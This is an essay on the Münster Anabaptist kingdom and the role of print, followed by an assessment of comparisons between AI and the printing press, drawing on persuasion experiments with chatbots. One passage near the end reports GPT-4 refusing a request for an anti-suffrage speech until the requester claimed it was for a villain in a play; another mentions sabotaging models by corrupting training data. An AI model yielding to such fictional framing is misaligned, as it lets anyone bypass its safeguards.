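Münster was a cathedral city in Westphalia with a bishop for its overlord, an elected council and unusually strong guilds. Merchants had brought in Luther's ideas, and weavers resented the competition of monastery workshops. GAMEO's *Münster Anabaptists* (1957), an article in a Mennonite encyclopedia, follows the city's path from there to Anabaptist rule. (Mennonites descend from the peaceful Anabaptists, and the article treats Münster as a perversion of their faith.)

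The central figure was Bernhard Rothmann, a chaplain at a church just outside Münster's walls. After visiting reformers in Wittenberg and Strasbourg, he returned in July 1531 and preached the new doctrine. The guilds protected him when the authorities tried to stop him. In February 1532 his followers took over St Lambert's, the main parish church, and by August evangelical preachers held every church except the cathedral. Their takeover was easier because Münster had three bishops in quick succession. In February 1533 the Lutheran prince Philipp of Hesse negotiated a settlement confirming the preachers in their posts, and in March the evangelical party won the council elections.

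Up to this point, Münster looked like dozens of other cities. But more radical preachers from Wassenberg, in the Duchy of Jülich, began arriving in 1532, and under their influence Rothmann turned against infant baptism. The Lutherans on the council staged a public debate in August 1533 to discredit him. GAMEO's *Rothmann, Bernhard (ca. 1495- ca. 1535)* (1958) describes how Rothmann beat their main speaker, an elderly humanist, so thoroughly that the council called off the debate, supposedly because the old man was tired. The council dismissed Rothmann, took him back under pressure from the guilds, and ordered him out of the city in December, but he stayed.

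On 5 January 1534 two of Matthijs's messengers arrived and baptized Rothmann and his fellow preachers, who secretly baptized others. Orton says over a thousand people were baptized soon afterwards, but wrongly places Matthijs in the city by then. On 9 February armed Anabaptists seized the town hall, and their Catholic and Lutheran opponents failed to dislodge them. On 23 February the Anabaptists gained legal control of the council, and Matthijs arrived the same day. Bernhard Knipperdolling, long a leader of the city's poorer inhabitants, became mayor. On 27 February the new rulers expelled everyone who refused baptism.

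The expulsions removed most of the opposition, and immigrants replaced the people who had been expelled. Preachers told Anabaptists in the Netherlands, where the Catholic authorities were hunting them down, that God had chosen Münster. Many set off by ship from Amsterdam across the Zuiderzee. The Dutch authorities stopped most of them and executed some, but large numbers reached Münster.

### The kingdom and the siege

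The bishop, Franz von Waldeck, laid siege to the city. At Easter 1534 Matthijs walked out of the gates with a few companions, apparently convinced that God would scatter the army, and the bishop's soldiers killed him. Jan van Leiden, a young Dutch tailor, took his place and appointed twelve elders to govern. In June Hille Feicken left the city to kill the bishop, as Judith had killed Holofernes in the Bible. The bishop's men caught her and executed her.

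The Anabaptists had already begun to pool their property, handing it to deacons who distributed it according to need. They followed the example of the first Christians in Jerusalem, as the Book of Acts describes them, though sharing property must also have been useful in a siege.

Polygamy had less support. Jan van Leiden introduced it against the advice of Rothmann and other preachers, citing the Old Testament patriarchs. By then women far outnumbered men in the city. Heinrich Mollenhecke led a revolt, which Jan crushed brutally. Deutschlandmuseum's *Theocracy in Münster* states that the future king had 16 wives, and one chronicler reports that Rothmann had nine.

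On 31 August the defenders repelled a major assault, and a local prophet proclaimed Jan king of the New Zion. His emblem was a globe pierced by two swords, showing his claim to the whole world. In October he sent out 27 apostles to win over other places. Authorities in the surrounding towns arrested the apostles, most of whom died. Another envoy, Jan van Geelen, tried to start "Zions" in Amsterdam and at Bolsward in Friesland, but the relief expected in Münster never came.

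By 1535 other princes were supplying troops, and the city was starving. On 25 June Heinrich Gresbeck, who had lived there throughout Anabaptist rule, showed the bishop's army a way in. The soldiers killed most of the men, but nobody found Rothmann's body. On 22 January 1536 executioners tortured Jan, Knipperdolling and another leader, Bernhard Krechting, to death. The bishop's government hung their bodies in iron cages from the tower of St Lambert's, where the cages remain.

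### What Rothmann printed, and when

Rothmann used print from the start. Kirchhoff's *Zur Wertung und Datierung der ersten evangelischen Schrift in Münster* lists three printed works from January 1532, issued in Cologne, Münster and Lübeck. Luther's colleague Johannes Bugenhagen arranged the Lübeck printing, so at this stage a Lutheran could recommend Rothmann's writing.

Rothmann's confession on baptism and the Lord's Supper, written with five other preachers, came out on 8 November 1533 from his own print shop. It is the best case for print as a cause of the takeover, because the council was trying to keep him out of the pulpit and the confession gave him another way to reach people two months before the first baptisms. But he had already argued against infant baptism in sermons and won a public debate on it. The confession also contains nothing about an approaching kingdom or the use of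 force, ideas that Matthijs's messengers introduced.

Rothmann's radical tracts justified decisions that other people had already made. He published his main work, the *Restitution*, in October 1534, eight months after the takeover. It argued that the church had fallen away from the truth in the second century and that God was now restoring it, first through Luther, then through Hoffman, Matthijs and Jan van Leiden, each going further than the last. Its 18 chapters include defences of common property, which he describes as already in place; polygamy, which he had opposed; and Christians' right to use the sword against ungodly rulers. In December he followed it with a tract on vengeance, which urged Anabaptists elsewhere to put on "the glorious armor of David".

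How far the Anabaptists' pamphlets travelled is disputed. Schmidt, in *Münster und das "Täuferreich" im Spiegel der Flugschriften 1534-1538*, says that they barely circulated beyond the area around the city, but according to a later addition to GAMEO's article, three of Rothmann's tracts helped to shape Dutch Anabaptism. Both could be right, since van Geelen carried the tract on vengeance through the Netherlands, and a few copies carried by a trusted messenger might matter a good deal to a persecuted group without reaching a wider public. Melanchthon wrote a refutation of the *Restitution*, which he probably read in a reprint that Philipp of Hesse had ordered. That hostile reprint may well have reached readers whom the besieged Anabaptists could not reach themselves.

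The Anabaptists are better known for destroying books. During the image-breaking of February 1534, they burned legal documents and papers from the city's and the bishop's archives. Deutschlandmuseum adds that Matthijs ordered the destruction of every book except the Bible. An early Lutheran history also reports a book burning in the cathedral square, although its author was an enemy of the Anabaptists. If the order was that sweeping, it did not last, since Rothmann was printing new books by the autumn. The order suggests that Matthijs cared more about controlling what people read than about print.

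Print therefore looks like a minor cause of Anabaptist rule in Münster. Strasbourg had a much larger printing trade, and Hoffman himself was there, yet its council locked him up. In Münster the guilds repeatedly stopped the council from removing one popular preacher. That gave the messengers an opportunity, and the expulsions and immigration then made the result hard to reverse. GAMEO puts much of the blame on persecution, which it argues could only have produced fanatics among people without good leaders. Persecution does help explain why so many people came, but Anabaptists elsewhere suffered it too, and most never took up arms.

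### The enemies' version

The authorities and their supporters benefited much more from the press. One bibliography lists at least 20 news pamphlets about Münster for 1535 alone. Schmidt observes that almost everything known about Anabaptist rule comes from its opponents, and that the pamphleteers he studied all wrote from outside the city. They were selling sensational stories, and the later pamphlets tend to contain more violence. One accuses the starving inhabitants of eating the bodies of people they had executed. Others deny that there was a famine, because defeating a well-stocked city made the army look more impressive. Some leave out Gresbeck's betrayal for the same reason. An Augsburg printer illustrated his pamphlet with a woodcut of a king preaching in a town square, but the text dates from before Jan van Leiden became king, and the woodcut was probably left over from a chronicle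 of Augsburg.

Theologians argued over who was to blame, as they had in 1525. In March 1534 the Catholic Johannes Cochlaeus published a reply to 21 articles that the bishop's officials had apparently compiled from supposed Anabaptist beliefs. One article held that men should lie on their stomachs during services and women on their backs. Cochlaeus traced the articles to Luther, sometimes by misquoting him. Luther replied in a preface that one might as well blame Jesus for Judas. In another preface he wrote that the devils in Münster sat on top of one another like toads, and he compared the affair to Müntzer's.

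Melanchthon's publications did the most damage to Anabaptists elsewhere. He knew that the Anabaptists arrested in Saxony and Hesse in 1535 and 1536 differed from those of Münster, but he argued that the Münster group had also begun by renouncing the sword, and that this proved Anabaptist humility and patience were "devilish hypocrisy". Peaceful Anabaptists had no answer to this, because behaving peacefully made them look more like the Münster group in its early days. Melanchthon was also pressing Philipp of Hesse, who preferred to banish Anabaptists, to punish them more harshly.

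The first historians worked from the same material. Sebastian Franck compiled his 1536 account largely from news pamphlets. The Lutheran Antonius Corvinus, writing under a false name, talked to eyewitnesses but told the story as proof that Wittenberg had been right. Bugenhagen, who had once helped Rothmann into print, wrote a preface. Hermann von Kerssenbrock, who had been at school in Münster when the movement began, wrote a long Latin history decades later. He declined to give the contents of Rothmann's tracts in German, in case they won new followers. Gresbeck, who had betrayed the city, wrote the only account by someone who lived through Anabaptist rule from start to finish. It was not published in full until 1853. There is no serious doubt about the executions, the expulsions or the king's wives, but accounts of Jan van Leiden's character conflict. Some pamphlets portray him as a violent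 lecher, others as a man of kingly bearing, and two as a simpleton whom Knipperdolling and Krechting led astray.

### Menno Simons and the peaceful Anabaptists

Jan van Geelen's efforts in the Netherlands ended in bloodshed. In the spring of 1535 a band of Anabaptists seized a monastery near Bolsward, and government troops stormed it and killed most of them. Menno Simons, a Catholic priest in a nearby village, had sympathized with some Anabaptist ideas but wrote against Jan van Leiden. He blamed himself for keeping his comfortable post while misguided people died for their beliefs. He left the priesthood in January 1536 and spent the rest of his life, much of it in hiding, gathering Anabaptists into congregations that refused to bear arms and did not expect a kingdom on earth. A small group under Jan van Batenburg kept robbing churches and killing people for some years, but Menno's followers,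 the Mennonites, outlasted them.

Menno spread his teaching through printed books as well as visits. Another peaceful group, around the engineer Pilgram Marpeck, published a revised translation of Rothmann's 1533 confession in 1542. They thought its case against infant baptism was worth keeping, but they inserted passages against the use of force. In Westphalia, small Anabaptist congregations survived for decades. A modern study that GAMEO cites describes those of 1612 as hard-working people whom their neighbours respected. The bishop at the time still set out to convert them, and many emigrated.

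## What the comparison with AI claims, and how it fares

Writers who compare AI with the printing press seldom mention the Peasants' War or Münster, and tend to cite the English Civil War, the Wars of Religion or the Reformation as a whole. They also rarely say which property of the press they have in mind, a complaint Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton make in *AI is (not) the new* (2026). Someone who expects AI to radicalize people might mean that it will connect them, persuade them or escape its makers' control, and the evidence for each is different.

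### Upheaval, or no forecast at all

The economist Samuel Hammond makes the most direct case for worry in the essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). Hammond assumes that widely available AI will be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press", which was also only an information technology and yet, in Hammond's account, led to civil wars and uprisings. Hammond argues that institutions depend on the cost of finding information, striking bargains and enforcing rules, so a technology that changes all these costs at once will leave many institutions badly adapted. For 2024 to 2027, Hammond forecast an internet of mostly machine-made content and a breakdown of shared narratives. By the 2040s, Hammond expected, AI would have revived dead ideologies such as communism, and rival utopian movements would dominate American politics.

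Hammond's main precedent, set out in the first Foundation for American Innovation essay, is the English Civil War. Cheap print made people more aware that their neighbours disagreed with them, and once Parliament's control of the press collapsed, which Hammond dates to 1643, religious radicals could more easily find each other and organize. But the war began in 1642, and censorship had started to fail in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it. The freedom of the press was therefore at least as much a result of the political crisis as a cause of it. Upper Swabia poses a similar problem, because the peasants there had organized before the Twelve Articles appeared in print.

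Hammond thinks AI could strengthen governments as well as weaken them. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the idea that free societies occupy a narrow corridor between an overbearing state and a feeble one. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state new powers of surveillance or by strengthening private groups until the state lost its legitimacy. The Peasants' War fits this two-sided account better than one of fragmentation alone, because the princes had won most of the war within months.

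The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws a different lesson from print. He argues that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring, and that it brought the scientific revolution as well as the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about particular AI scenarios and going ahead with AI anyway, partly because the old stability is ending whatever people do.

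Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody could say what would happen, but it would be odd to conclude that the ship was harmless. Alexander also warned against choosing convenient precedents, because the choice more or less decides the answer. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it.

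Cowen and Alexander were arguing about human extinction, but both arguments also apply to radical movements. Nobody in 1450 could have predicted Münster. By 1521, however, the emperor thought Luther's books were dangerous enough to ban, and Cowen accepts that people can make short-term forecasts, if imperfectly. Alexander's warning about precedents applies because choosing Münster as the model for AI assumes a violent outcome. The same presses also served dozens of cities where the council adopted the Reformation and stayed in charge.

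Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, has a theory that bears more directly on radicalization. In Clearer Thinking's *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022), Palmer calls it the Early Adopter effect. Learning a new medium takes money and effort, so the first to do so are often people shut out of the old media, and the authorities have not yet learned to police it. Fringe voices of every kind grow louder, and then frightened people call for censorship. Luther's followers took up pamphlets when the authorities controlled the pulpits. In twentieth-century America, gay groups, civil rights organizers and the Ku Klux Klan all used the mimeograph, a cheap duplicating machine.

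Chatbots fit this theory poorly. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within months of its release, far too many for outcasts to have been its only early users. Palmer has since argued, in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that language models are a further stage of one long computer revolution, just as pamphlets and newspapers were stages of print. Gutenberg went bankrupt because he had no way to distribute his Bibles, and printers took about forty years to make printing profitable. Palmer thinks pamphlets enabled the Reformation as mobile phones enabled the Arab Spring. If so, the digital counterpart of the 1525 Peasants' War may already have happened, without AI.

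Palmer is also much more hopeful than Hammond. *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023) counts Luther's Reformation among the great advances in freedom and says that the harm caused by a new medium depends on policy. This view is easier to hold about the start of the Reformation in 1517 than about the Peasants' War in 1525.

The two revolts hardly feature in the debate about AI, and no prominent writer on AI seems to have built an argument on either. *How the First "Viral" Media Spawned a Peasant Uprising in Germany*, in the online art magazine Hyperallergic, names the Peasants' War but compares its pamphlets to viral media. Kaufmann compares Luther's generation with "digital natives", the people who grew up with computers. Some historians of the book distrust the whole comparison. Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, criticizes AI's promoters for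 repeating that slogan as though it were history. Drimmer is criticizing optimists, but the same criticism applies to pessimists who say that the press caused revolts.

### Connecting people with a grievance

Printers helped the rebels of 1525 chiefly by spreading one list of demands. Sebastian Lotzer condensed 300 complaints into the list's twelve articles in only a couple of weeks. A language model could do that in seconds, but the hard part was getting the list to Thuringia and Alsace. A chatbot does not do that, because it answers one person at a time and does not put its users in touch with each other. Phones and social networks already spread messages and connect people, so here AI probably adds little to what the internet has done.

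One of Hammond's own forecasts counts against the comparison. Hammond expects that as bots fill the open internet, platforms will restrict access and conversation will move to secure private channels. Strangers would then have more trouble reaching each other. Members of a closed group might still push one another towards extremes, but a movement like that of 1525 also has to spread between groups.

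AI may matter more as a grievance than as a medium. Nobody in 1525 rose against the printing press, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people who lose work or autonomy to AI to organize against it. Everyone whose living depends on AI companies would be on the other side. Jedlička's early signs of resistance include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and screenwriters' collective bargaining over AI. Jedlička accepts that these protests are far too small to stop AI's spread, and compares them to those of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and achieved little that lasted. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were.

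Jedlička also argues that people may act on what they expect from AI before it happens, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. The sixteenth century has better examples of this than the Luddites. In a talk summarized in the University of Siegen's *The Peasants' War. A media event*, Kaufmann mentioned that astrologers had forecast peasant uprisings for 1524. It is hard to know whether those forecasts moved any peasant to revolt. The effect is much clearer in Münster, because Dutch Anabaptists boarded ships after preachers told them God had chosen the city. Some current predictions about AI are just as dramatic, and people who believe them could have similarly strong reasons to act.

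### Losing control of a model

Luther could not stop printers from copying his pamphlets, or his enemies from printing his attack on the peasants without the plea for peace that went with it. The closest modern equivalent is an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models. Its developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) describes open-source AI as having released a powerful technology "into the wild".

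Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what other people can do with such a model. They used 56,283 political conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a small Llama model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9, about the same as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI.

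A model as small as that can run on a laptop, but the second model was a version of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not published, and its training data came from a very large pool of recruited participants. A government or a rich campaign could probably find substitutes for both, while a handful of zealots would have more trouble, at least until somebody published a ready-made version.

When developers do publish a model, they lose more control than Luther did. Even careless reprints kept roughly what he had written, but people can alter a model to argue for anything. No authority could confiscate most copies of a file that people have downloaded all over the world, as Nuremberg's council could with a Müntzer pamphlet. Hammond values open models as a check on monopoly but fears that releasing dangerous abilities too early would provoke the surveillance state that advocates of openness want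 to avoid.

### Persuasion and recruitment

The same experiments are the best evidence here on how well chatbots persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is a difference between two averages:

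- Effect = average opinion after a persuasive conversation − average opinion in a control group

A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. This is close to comparing a preacher with a pamphlet. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, added only 0.43 points on average to its persuasive effect. Telling a model to provide information did much more, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. With that instruction, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Lotzer likewise gave readers biblical support for the peasants' demands, but a literate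 reader could look up the passages, while few people will check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well persuade better. If the trend has held, size alone would not make a huge difference, since using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer's training decisions can matter more than the model's scale.

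None of this evidence measures radicalization. The participants shifted somewhat along a scale on ordinary political questions, and nobody asked them to join a movement or use violence. A chatbot can't pressure people the way neighbours and passing bands did in 1525. It might help a recruiter start a conversation, but the effect faded over a month, which suggests that a movement would still need companionship and commitment to keep people.

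Outside an experiment, an extremist must also get people to talk to a chatbot without paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who had to stay for at least two turns of conversation but stayed for seven on average. The reformers had preachers whom villagers already trusted, and a movement that used AI would probably need someone similar to bring people to it.

### Many creeds or a few models

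Hammond expects AI to break up shared belief, but Qadri and colleagues describe how it may lead users to see a consensus that nobody reached. A language model blends its sources into one fluent answer, so a claim from a scientific paper and a claim from an internet forum can come out in the same prose. Users do not see which views were common in the training data and which were marginal. Qadri and colleagues reason from how the models work and do not measure anyone's opinions.

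They also argue that the split in the Church depended on vernacular translations and on princes who protected reformers, and so was not an inevitable result of the press. The contrast between Strasbourg, with its many presses, and Münster supports this view. Their claim that print ended the errors of hand-copying is less convincing, because Luther's reprinters introduced many errors of their own.

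*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarizes experimental work by Fisher and colleagues, in which models with a partisan bias shifted people's policy opinions and their choices about how to divide a budget toward that bias. The shift occurred even when the bias ran against a person's own party, and recognizing the bias gave little protection. If most of a country relied on one such model, its citizens' opinions would presumably move closer together, but they might move apart if the left and the right each had their own model. The technology itself does not determine which would happen, since Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned.

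The number of widely used models, and who trains them, may matter more. Jedlička notes that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions and that Elon Musk has promoted his company's chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke". If such differences grow, they could produce a few large blocs, each fairly uniform. That would resemble the Empire later in the century, when rulers imposed one creed on each territory, more than it would resemble Münster.

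### What a press could not do

Unlike a printing press, an AI model can write the text itself. Villagers in 1525 depended on the few people who could turn complaints into a programme, but a model can now do this competently for any group. This helps small radical groups, but it also helps their opponents, and Luther's side already had far more writers than Müntzer's.

A model also gives each user a separate answer. This makes it more persuasive than a pamphlet, and harder to refute, because critics cannot answer a conversation they never see. But separate answers also make it harder to build a movement. Rebels who barely knew what was in the Twelve Articles could still rally to them because everyone meant the same document. Private conversations with a model do not produce a shared document like that unless somebody uses the model to promote a single text.

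Unlike Charles V, the companies that run the leading models can change or withdraw the product everywhere at once. When Palmer asked GPT-3.5 for a speech in favour of taking the vote from the poor, it wrote one. GPT-4 refused until Palmer pretended that the speech was for a villain in a play. Users can get around such controls, but the controls still make the popular chatbots less useful to extremists than a press in a friendly city was. They would also let a company, or a government that controlled it, slant the answers that a very large number of people receive, which is closer to Bullock and colleagues' despotic state than to a peasant revolt.

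The difference that most weakens the precedent is that AI agents can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The peasants and the Anabaptists needed thousands of people to march, carry messages and hold walls, so they first had to persuade or frighten thousands. Hammond points out that 19 men carried out the attacks of September 2001 and changed security for everyone. If agents let a group that small do more damage, mass persuasion matters less, and Jan van Batenburg's few robbers and killers might be a better precedent than the peasant armies.

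Rulers can use AI agents as well. Jedlička criticizes forecasters who assume that AI-assisted security forces would simply prevent a revolution, and expects more popular resistance than they do. But the forecasters are partly right, because some of the Swabian League's troops refused to march in 1525, and a government with automated forces would depend much less on its soldiers' consent.
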